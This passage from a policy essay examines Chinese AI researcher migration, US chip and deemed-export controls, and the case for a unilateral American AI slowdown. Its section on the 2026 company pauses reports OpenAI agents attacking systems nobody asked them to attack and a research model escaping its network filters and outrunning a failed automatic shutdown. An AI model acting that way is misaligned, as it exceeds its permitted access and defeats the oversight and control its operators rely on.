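Still, the exit ban worked only because the founders went to Beijing when officials summoned them. China has no similar power over a researcher who has settled in California and doesn't need to go back, unless it puts pressure on their family or threatens their property. Future founders may refuse such a summons and stay in Singapore, or leave China earlier in life, before they have anything officials would want to keep in the country.

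### Researchers whom both governments suspect

American visa rules and Chinese exit bans both keep some Chinese researchers in China. When an American consular officer refuses a visa to a graduate of a Chinese military university, China keeps an engineer without having to ban anyone from traveling. If Chinese officials are right that foreign employers threaten their supply of talent, American visa rules help protect that supply.

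Much of the harm falls on researchers. Sheehan and Zhuang report that in a 2021 survey of university researchers who identify as Chinese, 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Several Chinese engineers also told Sheehan and Zhuang that American customs officers had confiscated and searched their electronic devices or those of friends and colleagues. Hu lost his university post during the prosecution, but the university reinstated him after his acquittal.

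Suspicion can reduce the amount of research even if nobody moves. Flynn and colleagues estimate that anti-Chinese sentiment lowered the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2 to 6%. If the effect is the same in AI, and ethnically Chinese researchers do a quarter to a third of American work in the field, the loss would be between 0.5% and 2% of American AI research. This is small, but it recurs every year and doesn't show up in counts of departures.

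The position is especially awkward for researchers whom either state might want. A Chinese student at the University of Florida who works on advanced sensors with military uses told KrASIA about considering permanent residency and a job with an American defense company. An American security officer would have questions about such an applicant, and Chinese officials might too the next time the student went home to see family.

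Ordinary contact has also become risky. Applying to a Chinese talent program is legal for most people in the United States, yet prosecutors used Ding's application as evidence at his trial. Someone who avoids all contact with China looks safer to an American employer, but gives up the colleagues and family ties that made brain circulation possible.

### How much movement has changed so far

Restrictions have probably done more to reduce the number of Chinese students coming to the United States than to increase the number of established researchers leaving. It is unclear how much of the shift toward working in China they explain, but a rough calculation suggests less than half. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of leading Chinese-origin researchers who worked in the United States fell from about 39% to 25%, or 14 percentage points. If tension made these researchers 16% less likely to come,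 as Flynn and colleagues found for doctoral students, the share would have fallen by only about six points.

This applies an estimate for students in all sciences between 2016 and 2019 to AI researchers several years later. The true share could be higher, because restrictions have tightened since 2019, or lower, because Chinese companies now offer jobs that didn't exist then. Better evidence would come from comparing applicants just covered by the 2020 proclamation with those just outside it, such as graduates of two similar universities, only one of which had the forbidden ties. This is difficult because the government has never published a full list of universities with those ties.

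The effects of the newest measures won't be visible for some time. A student deterred by the visa revocations of 2025 would have finished an American doctorate in about 2030, so the loss won't appear in workforce counts until then. The $103,265 fee isn't in force. China's exit rules are less than three months old, and they could discourage the returns that Beijing wants. A Chinese researcher in California could once spend two years at a company in Hangzhou and then come back. Now Chinese officials might not allow the return trip, and an employer might have to pay the new fee for another American visa. Some researchers will respond by moving back to China permanently, but if more of them decide never to go, China will have lost some of the returnees it spends so much to recruit.

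## Export controls on chips and on know-how

Governments can also try to control what people take with them. Officials can stop chips at a border, but people carry know-how in their heads and still have it after they share it. American export law nevertheless covers both, and it can treat a conversation between two engineers in California as an export to China.

### Chip controls in late 2026

The current system dates from October 7, 2022, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS began requiring licenses to send China the most powerful AI chips, the computers that contain them, and equipment for making advanced chips. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so the US government can stop a Taiwanese manufacturer from supplying a Chinese customer.

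Since 2023 the license requirement has depended on a buyer's corporate ties as well as its location. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that it applies to any buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by opening a subsidiary elsewhere. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to AI chips, to the controls.

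In January 2026 the Trump administration loosened the rules for chips such as NVIDIA's H200, which is powerful but no longer the company's best. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that a license would be refused with a separate review of each application. According to the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of those to American customers, and buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely.

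In July, a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing was also limiting purchases. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland.

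NVIDIA sold China $2.4 billion of these licensed products in the quarter ending October 25, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That would be about 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each.

#### Renting instead of buying

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced NVIDIA chip could often rent time on one in another country. A rule that took effect on November 19 restricts this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a license if they know their chips will go into a data center that provides a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million points on the government's scale of processing performance. NVIDIA's H100 rates just under 16,000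 points, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027 to get a license. Morrison Foerster says some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable, so the dispute may continue in court.

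Even physical chips get past the controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted NVIDIA chips that together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is almost nine times the power of the AI chips running at Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest.

### When teaching a colleague is an export

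A *deemed export* is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. Consider an invented engineer, Mei, who is a Chinese citizen and works on a temporary visa for a chip designer in California. Before a colleague shows Mei an unpublished chip design, the company has to work through four questions:

1. *Do the export rules cover the information at all?* They don't cover published information, but this design is a company secret.
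2. *Would sending it to China require a license?* For many advanced chip designs and manufacturing methods, it would.
3. *Is Mei a foreign person?* Yes, because Mei is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. The law also exempts certain refugees and people with asylum.
4. *Which country counts?* The law uses a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, which for Mei is China.

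The company therefore needs a license before it gives Mei the files or explains the design aloud. If Mei had become a permanent resident of Canada after growing up in China, the same conversation would count as an export to Canada and might not need a license. Letting Mei run programs on the finished chip is a deemed export only if it reveals the controlled technology.

Once Mei becomes a permanent resident of the United States, the company no longer needs a deemed export license to share the design with Mei. But Mei still needs permission to send it to Shanghai, because that would be an ordinary export.

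The answer also changes if Mei joins a university project. The rules exempt *fundamental research*, research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. A professor who is designing an experimental chip and plans to publish the results can discuss the work freely with Mei. But if a company lends the laboratory a secret design, the rules still apply to that design.

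The biggest gap for AI is that the export list covers a lot of technology for making chips but has no general entry for ways to train a language model. Mei could usually join OpenAI and learn how to run a large training project without a deemed export license, even though none of that work was public. In 2023 BIS also exempted deemed exports from the special license requirements it had created for AI chips, although older controls on chip technology still applied. Prosecutors relied on trade-secret law in the case against Linwei Ding, who copied Google's files.

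The deemed export rule is also a poor match for how people move. It treats learning something as taking it home, but most of the Chinese AI researchers in the Carnegie follow-up stayed in the United States. On the other hand, someone with a green card can learn the same secrets without a license and move back later. They may then remember enough to help a Chinese company without sending any documents.

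### Americans in Chinese chip companies

The October 2022 rules also required *US persons*, who include citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, to get a license before supporting the production of advanced chips in China. For processors, "advanced" meant made with a process of roughly 14 or 16 nanometers or below. The requirement applied even if an American serviced a Japanese machine with Japanese parts, because BIS was controlling the person's help rather than the goods.

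Under one rule, a green card would therefore let Mei learn chip secrets in California without a license, but under the other it would stop Mei from taking many engineering jobs in Shanghai.

The rule caused immediate disruption. *The Wall Street Journal* counted at least 43 American citizens in senior positions at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. The *Financial Times* reported that the memory maker YMTC had asked American staff in core technical jobs to leave. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. BIS later exempted many Americans who worked for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, but not those employed by Chinese companies.

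One of the 43 was probably Gerald Yin, who had worked in Silicon Valley for about two decades before he returned to China and founded AMEC, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment. Yin stayed at AMEC, and its annual report for 2024 listed him as a Chinese citizen again. A government can use this kind of control against people who value their American passport or green card, but not against engineers who never had either, and China now trains more of these engineers.

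### Model weights and joint research

In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to control the export of some AI models' *weights*, or trained parameters. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the control applied only to advanced models with closed weights. The threshold was 10²⁶ calculations during training. By Luong's figures, xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max about 1.5 × 10²⁵, so only the American model met the threshold.

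Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* explains that the rule exempted published model weights. Without that exemption, the government would have had to treat uploading a model to a public website as an export to every country. The rule also limited cloud computing by presuming that certain cloud services for Chinese AI developers would lead to unlicensed exports of model weights, according to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*.

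The control on model weights had little practical effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed the control in November 2026, in the same measure that restricted remote access to chips. Exporting closed model weights now requires no special license, so keeping them secret depends mostly on the companies' own security.

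Some members of Congress also want to restrict joint research. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would ban American companies from doing AI research in China or with Chinese companies. If such a law had existed in 2015, Microsoft could not have run the Beijing laboratory that designed ResNet. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027.

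The SAFE Research Act would cut off federal science funding for researchers who had worked with certain institutions in China and other rival countries. The House attached a version to its annual defense bill in 2025, but the final law left it out.

### Does talent defeat export controls?

According to the argument that talent defeats export controls, China has enough good researchers to train frontier models, and they can make up for weaker chips with better methods, so chip restrictions delay Chinese companies but can't keep them from the frontier. A Hoover Institution study of DeepSeek supports the first claim, finding that most DeepSeek authors with known careers had never held a post outside China. Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, summarizes the study's conclusion as a warning that visa limits and export controls alone can't close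 the talent gap.

That conclusion is probably correct, but chip controls are meant to keep good researchers short of computing capacity, not to close a talent gap. Someone who returns from Google to Hangzhou brings experience of large training projects, but some of that experience is useful only with a number of chips comparable to Google's.

#### How large the computing gap is

The shortage is easiest to see in individual data centers. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units on Huawei's buildings in satellite images to estimate how much power the equipment inside could use. They combined this with sales data to estimate how many Huawei chips were running there. Their estimate was equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the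 world. The uncertainty range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity, not counting any uncertainty about Colossus 2 itself.

Horinger and Colossus 2 are only two sites, and other measures give quite different gaps.

| Measure | China | United States | China as a share of the US figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips made in 2026 (Epoch AI) | Huawei: 880,000 H100-equivalents | NVIDIA: 23 million | 4% |
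| One of the largest AI data centers (Cottier and Bye) | Horinger: 81,000 H100-equivalents | Colossus 2: about 1.1 million | 7% |
| Share of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 (Bogaart and colleagues) | 10% | 72% | 14% |
| Power capacity of all data centers | 24 gigawatts | 56 gigawatts | 43% |

The last row comes from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). The row includes ordinary data centers, but it still suggests that China is much shorter on chips than on buildings and electricity.

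China's share of existing capacity is also much higher than Huawei's output relative to NVIDIA's. Other Chinese chip designers account for some of the difference, but much of it probably comes from foreign chips that China bought before the controls took effect, bought under license, or obtained through smugglers. If those supplies ended, China's share would fall.

Huawei can't easily fill the gap. Epoch AI finds that Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, and that its output could stay at around 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028 if it uses only Chinese-made memory. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 also depended on foreign suppliers, with a teardown finding processor parts from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korean companies.

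The gap between Huawei's and NVIDIA's output is large, but some supporters of the controls exaggerate it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 wouldn't bring it to half of NVIDIA's output. If Huawei produces nearly 4% as much computing power as NVIDIA this year, a hundredfold increase would bring it to nearly four times NVIDIA's current output. The claim would then be true only if NVIDIA's output also grew about eightfold.

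#### What Chinese laboratories do with fewer chips

The best evidence for the talent argument is that the chip shortage seems to have had little effect on the quality of Chinese models. Frontier developers have roughly quadrupled their training computation every year. At that rate, the 33-fold difference in training computation between Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max corresponds to about two and a half years, yet most estimates put the best Chinese models only months behind.

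Efficient methods explain part of this. Luong reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion of them, about 3%, for each token. Chinese developers also learn from American papers and models, so better methods needn't all come from better researchers.

These methods help American companies too. If a published technique halves the computation that a model needs, a company with 100,000 chips can do the work of 200,000, and a company with a million can do the work of two million. The ratio between them stays at ten to one. The smaller company can now build a model that was previously out of its reach, but its rival can build a bigger one. Efficiency gains therefore weaken export controls more if the goal is to keep China below a fixed level of ability than if the goal is to preserve an American lead.

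Computing capacity also determines how many people can use a model and how many experiments its developer can run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones but argued that America's larger total capacity would still matter for economic change and technological leadership. If AI systems do more of the research themselves, chips will increasingly replace researchers, and China's large supply of talent will matter less.

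According to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026), Chinese AI scientists put the chance of overtaking American companies below 20%, and a shortage of computing power is one of the main reasons. They have some incentive to complain about a shortage, since it helps them ask for more money and chips, but their account fits the other evidence.

#### Foreign data centers and Huawei chips

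Renting chips abroad has let Chinese researchers use American hardware without leaving home. The amount must have been large, since SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or canceled after the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Some of that business may not be lost, and the rule has been in force for less than three weeks. But comparisons based on data centers inside China, such as Horinger, leave out the capacity that Chinese companies were using abroad.

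The other alternative is Huawei. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). Each has about half the performance of an H100, so together they would provide roughly as much computing power as the Horinger site does now. They would also take half of the roughly 320,000 chips of this type that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so other Chinese developers might have to wait.

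TechNode reported in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models. But running a finished model is easier than training a new one. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep choosing Western chips for training when they can get them.

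This preference may be weakening. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. If the claim is true, Chinese hardware is good enough for very large training projects, though probably at a higher cost.

### Which controls survive the movement of people

The evidence on researcher migration counts most against controls on AI know-how. A wider deemed export rule could keep Chinese engineers at American companies from learning the most valuable training methods, but most of those engineers stay in the United States, where their employers need them to know these methods. The rule would also not affect researchers who train entirely in China. A ban on joint research looks even worse, because Chinese researchers could still read American papers, while Americans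 would lose colleagues who do some of the best work in the field.

Controls on closed model weights are less vulnerable to migration, because nobody can memorize hundreds of billions of numbers and take them home. But a thief can copy the file in hours, and Chinese companies often release comparable models some months later. There is a reasonable case for protecting the weights of a model with dangerous abilities, even if this only delays others by a few months, though good security inside the company would probably do more than a licensing rule.

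Limits on chipmaking know-how are easier to defend, because much of it is tacit and takes years to acquire. Individual engineers with this knowledge also threaten the chip controls most. Liang Mong-song, a Taiwanese engineer, worked at TSMC and then Samsung before joining SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, in 2017. SMIC advanced quickly while he helped lead it, though it is hard to know how much of that was due to him. An engineer like Liang could weaken the controls more than a group of returning AI researchers, because he helps China make the chips those researchers lack.

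But even skilled engineers need the right machines. SMIC still can't buy the most advanced chip-printing equipment, and Epoch AI estimates that its best process fits only half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process NVIDIA uses for its newest chips. The evidence on migration therefore weakens the case for controls on chips and chipmaking equipment less than the case for other controls, despite smuggling and repeated policy changes in Washington.

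Chips are the most national part of AI in the sense that a government can keep other countries from having them. They are much less national in origin or location, since NVIDIA depends on Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines and South Korean memory. The American government can deny these chips to China only while companies in all of those places comply. Each year the denial continues, Huawei gains more customers who might otherwise have bought from NVIDIA.

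## What happens if one country slows down alone

Washington uses export controls to hold China back and protect an American lead in AI. Some people in the industry would rather give up part of that lead for safety. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow improvements in their models' capabilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

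The usual objection has three premises:

1. If the United States slows down, China keeps its pace.
2. China therefore takes the lead.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse than the risks of going fast.

Donald Trump made the objection the day after Amodei's call, telling reporters that he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). Leavy (2026) makes the same point in the title of a commentary, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The argument was already common in 2025, when OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", a line that Abiri quotes.

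Abiri took the opposite side that year, writing that "sacrificing permanent safety for temporary speed makes no sense" when leads disappear within months. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a response to Amodei from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, goes further and recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible.

Amodei accepts part of the objection. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants to develop AI more slowly and still build it before China does.

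### Does China keep its pace?

The spillover model from the section on how AI knowledge crosses borders can test the first premise. In that model, each country benefits from its own research effort and from a fraction *b* of the other's. Suppose the United States cuts its effort by *D*, and a fraction *m* of the lost effort, the relocated share, moves to China. China gains *mD* of research at home but loses *bD* that used to reach it from America:

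*change in Chinese knowledge = mD − bD = D(m − b)*

So China slows down too whenever *b* is larger than *m*. For example, suppose the United States starts with an effort of 10 and China with 6, and *b* is 0.75. The United States cuts its effort by 2, and a quarter of that effort moves to China.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| American effort | 10 | 8 |
| Chinese effort | 6 | 6.5 |
| American knowledge | 14.5 | 12.9 |
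| Chinese knowledge | 13.5 | 12.5 |
| American lead | 1 | 0.4 |

The numbers are invented. They are easiest to read as what each country learns in a year, since a slowdown doesn't make anyone forget what they already know. China gains half a unit of effort but loses one and a half units of spillovers, so it learns less than before even though more people are working there.

Other values of *m* and *b* can reverse the result. The next table gives the change in Chinese knowledge for the same American cut of 2.

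| | *m* = 0 | *m* = 0.25 | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 0.25 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +1 |
| *b* = 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| *b* = 0.75 | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

The first premise is exactly right only where the table shows a zero. To the right of the zeros, it does not go far enough, because an American slowdown would speed China up.

#### China could slow down and still take the lead

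The second premise doesn't depend on the first as much as the word "therefore" suggests. After the cut, the American lead is

*lead = (1 − b) · (x(US) − x(China) − D(1 + m))*

The United States stays ahead as long as *D(1 + m)* is smaller than the original difference in effort, which is 4 in the example. With *m* at 0.25, it stays ahead if it cuts less than 3.2 units. If it cuts 4, the United States learns 11.25 units and China learns 11.5. China then leads, although it learns two units less than before the slowdown.

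A high *b* keeps the two countries close together but doesn't affect which one leads. If the United States fell behind, it could follow China closely, as China follows it now. That would require Chinese companies to keep publishing as much as they do today, and they might publish less if they were ahead.

### Where the researchers would go

Nobody has measured the relocated share for AI, because no country has tried slowing down. But the migration figures give a rough ceiling. Chinese graduates make up 35% to 42% of the leading researchers who work in the United States, and in Yu Xie's study about two thirds of the Chinese-origin scientists who left the country went to China. If a slowdown drove every affected researcher abroad, and two thirds of those of Chinese origin but nobody else went to China, *m* would be between 0.23 and 0.28. If one in five left, it would be about 0.05.

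The ceiling is not strict, because Chinese companies could offer enough money to attract people from elsewhere, although few foreign researchers have moved to China so far. The researchers who moved might also be better than average. On the other hand, a slowdown would leave many people in their jobs with different work to do, and they would add nothing to *m*. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company shifted resources toward safety when it slowed its training in August 2026.

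Others might move to a third country, and Singapore is an obvious candidate. Between 2022 and 2025, the National University of Singapore rose from 25th to 13th in the Carnegie Endowment ranking of institutions by AI talent, and Nanyang Technological University rose from 29th to 16th. Suppose another quarter of the lost American effort moved to Singapore, and researchers there published freely enough that both rivals benefited from three quarters of it. China would then learn 12.9 instead of 12.5, and the United States 13.25 instead of 12.9. The lead would be the same, but the slowdown would have gained less time.

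If only one company slows down, its staff can also move to a nearby competitor, and the country as a whole might hardly slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is".

People who move to China will find fewer chips there. If half of the lost effort moved but the movers got only half as much done because they lacked computing power, *m* would be 0.25 rather than 0.5. The shortage matters most for engineers who run the largest training projects. Someone whose best ideas are about efficient training might lose much less, and might even be more useful to a company short of chips.

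#### Stem cells

American limits on stem-cell research are one of the closer precedents. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use private money to work on new lines. *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), by Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern, estimates that American research output fell 35% to 40% below what it would have been without the policy. The shortfall occurred mostly between 2001 and 2003, and output then recovered. Much of the recovery came from researchers at elite American universities and Americans who worked with foreign partners.

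Some scientists did leave. Roger Pedersen, a prominent stem-cell researcher in San Francisco, moved to Cambridge in England in 2001. But much of the affected research seems to have found other support at home. In 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research, so a scientist in Boston who wanted fewer restrictions could move to Los Angeles without leaving the country.

That is reassuring about *m*, but less so about whether a slowdown would work. A federal limit that did not restrict private funding held American science back for only a few years. Private companies pay for nearly all frontier AI, so limiting federal grants would do very little. A government would have to restrict the companies directly, and that stricter rule might drive more people abroad than the stem-cell policy did. But stem-cell scientists could set up a laboratory in another country fairly cheaply,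 which nobody can do with a frontier training project.

#### Carbon leakage

Economists have studied a similar problem more extensively. When one group of countries limits carbon emissions, factories may move to places with laxer rules. *Carbon leakage* is the increase in emissions elsewhere divided by the cut at home, so it is similar to *m*. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion reviewed 25 studies in 2014 and found estimates mostly between 5% and 25%, with an average of 14%, for policies without a carbon tariff at the border. Most of these estimates come from simulations. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan instead examined trade data from European manufacturing and found no evidence that the European Union's carbon market had caused leakage.

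Much of the leakage in the simulations comes through fuel prices rather than factories moving abroad. Countries that limit emissions buy less coal and oil, the world price falls, and other countries burn more. The chip market could work the same way. If American companies trained fewer models, NVIDIA would have more chips to sell to others, and Chinese companies would like to buy them. Export controls block most of those sales, so an American slowdown would probably cause less leakage with the controls than without them.

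Spillovers can also make leakage negative. Reyer Gerlagh and Onno Kuik added them to a simulation in 2014, so that cleaner methods developed under strict rules spread to countries with lax ones. Even moderate spillovers made emissions elsewhere fall. The AI model has the same structure, but an AI slowdown reduces the knowledge that spreads, whereas climate policy adds to it.

Neither precedent gives a number for AI, but both suggest that people tend to overestimate how much activity moves abroad. If *m* were as low as 0.14, China would slow down whenever more than 14% of American work reached it.

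### Secrecy and delay

The value of *b* is harder to estimate, because the small gap between American and Chinese models could come from spillovers or from Chinese researchers making the same discoveries themselves. If they make the discoveries themselves, China would keep its pace, much as the first premise assumes.

American secrecy could also make *b* lower for China than for the United States. If China benefits from only a quarter of American work and the relocated share is also a quarter, the two effects cancel out and Chinese progress doesn't change. The argument against slowing down is therefore strongest when American work is secret.

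Spillovers also take time. If American companies slowed down tomorrow, Chinese developers could spend the next few months catching up with work the Americans had already finished. A slowdown shorter than that would mostly narrow the American lead. China's pace would fall only later, as it ran out of recent American results to learn from.

### How China might respond

The calculations so far assume that Chinese effort changes only when people move. In the main example, China learns one unit less after the American slowdown. If it responded by raising its effort by one unit, from 6.5 to 7.5, it would be back to 13.5, its level before the slowdown. The American lead would shrink to about 0.1.

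D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's original model of two companies gives one reason to expect the opposite when *b* is high. If a company learns a lot from its rival and the rival does less research, the company's own costs stay higher and it sells less, so further research is worth less to it. In the model, a company responds to a rival's cut by doing less research if *b* is above one half, and more if *b* is below it. But governments care about power as well as sales, and China might see an American slowdown as a chance to overtake the United States.

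Beijing might not see a slowdown as friendly. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Trump describes Amodei's proposal as helping China, while Chinese state media describe it as an American strategy of containment. The Chinese suspicion is easier to understand because Amodei also wants Washington to keep its export controls. Experts quoted by Qi in Global Times said that Americans who support a slowdown and those who oppose it both want to hold China back.

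Chip supply would limit how far Chinese companies could speed up, whatever officials wanted. A laboratory that already uses every chip it can get won't train a larger model just because Anthropic has postponed one. The Chinese government could pool other companies' computing power in one project, but it has not done so yet.

Amodei's answer to the objection relies partly on this. In Mowshowitz's summary (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026), Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. In the main example, though, keeping the lead at 1 after the American cut would require reducing Chinese effort from 6.5 to 4, a cut of nearly 40% and almost twice the American percentage.

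### The company pauses of 2026

Three recent pauses come closer to a real test, although none involved a whole country. OpenAI announced the first on August 18. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and to early signs that a coming model might have critical cybersecurity abilities. For two weeks, the company stopped some of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning project on hold, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

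The second pause followed an escape on September 20. An internal research model was supposed to be offline, but it found a gap in the network's filters and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. TechSpot reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. The pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

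Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had delayed *pretraining* its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and was not responding to an incident. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. StanislavKrym (2026) posted this passage on the forum LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

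One commenter there asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't easily check this. Another commenter thought an employee would expose the company if the pause were fake.

Anthropic delayed one training project but did not stop its research, so most of the work that leads to better models continued. Lifland estimates that the delay is much less substantial than it sounds. In the AI Futures Project's model, it postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. He expects a larger effect from *waiting periods*, during which a company may not use a new model to help build more capable ones.

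| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks for AI that fully automates AI research, 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same two milestones |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day period as an experiment, and Amodei proposes the longer one for legislation. The estimates assume that companies keep to the waiting periods throughout the acceleration of AI research, and Lifland calls those for the longer period very uncertain. The estimates are still useful for comparing the drawbacks of the two periods. A delay of two or three days adds very little safety, but it can't reduce the United States' lead by much.

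The pauses show that a leading company can stop its largest projects at short notice and restart them. They provide almost no evidence about *m* or *b*, because hardly anyone emigrates over a pause of eleven days or six weeks, and other American companies kept working. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, three weeks after OpenAI's second pause ended, but it must have done much of the work earlier. Even if American slowdowns hold Chinese companies back, the effect of pauses this short would not show up in their release dates.

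A country could slow down for longer, but probably only through its government. Companies risk breaking competition law if they agree among themselves to slow down. TechSpot reports that Sam Altman's support for Amodei's proposal had helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit by late September. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination between companies would need government support.

### How much time a lead can buy

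In his September essay, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Two months later, he put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. If China keeps its pace, that lead is too short to provide the extra year or two. The United States could stop for six to twelve months or go at half speed for twice as long, but either way it would delay its own progress by only six to twelve months before China caught up.

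If China slows down as well, the same lead lasts longer. Suppose the United States goes at half its usual speed and China at three quarters of its own. A six-month American lead then lasts two years, in which the United States makes one year's worth of progress. It gains an extra year, compared with six months if China had kept its usual speed. A twelve-month lead would gain it two years, which is about what Amodei wants.

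Spillovers support the case for slowing down by weakening the claim that China's pace is independent of America's. But they are also one reason the US lead is only months long, which limits how long the US could slow down before losing it. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. With a lead of that length, even the favorable case would give the US only eight months.

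RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thinks Chinese companies have started to fall behind because American companies have made it much harder for them to train on American models' outputs. If so, the United States has more time to slow down before China catches up. But Chinese companies that learn less from American models would also slow down less when American companies did. There is little evidence so far that the gap is growing.

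Lifland doubts that the lead is long enough in any of these cases. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, so a slowdown would probably need China's agreement. He would still have the United States pause first, partly to show Beijing that it was serious. If negotiations failed, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. A short lead might be enough for a unilateral pause that is meant only as a first step.

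#### Would a Chinese lead be worse?

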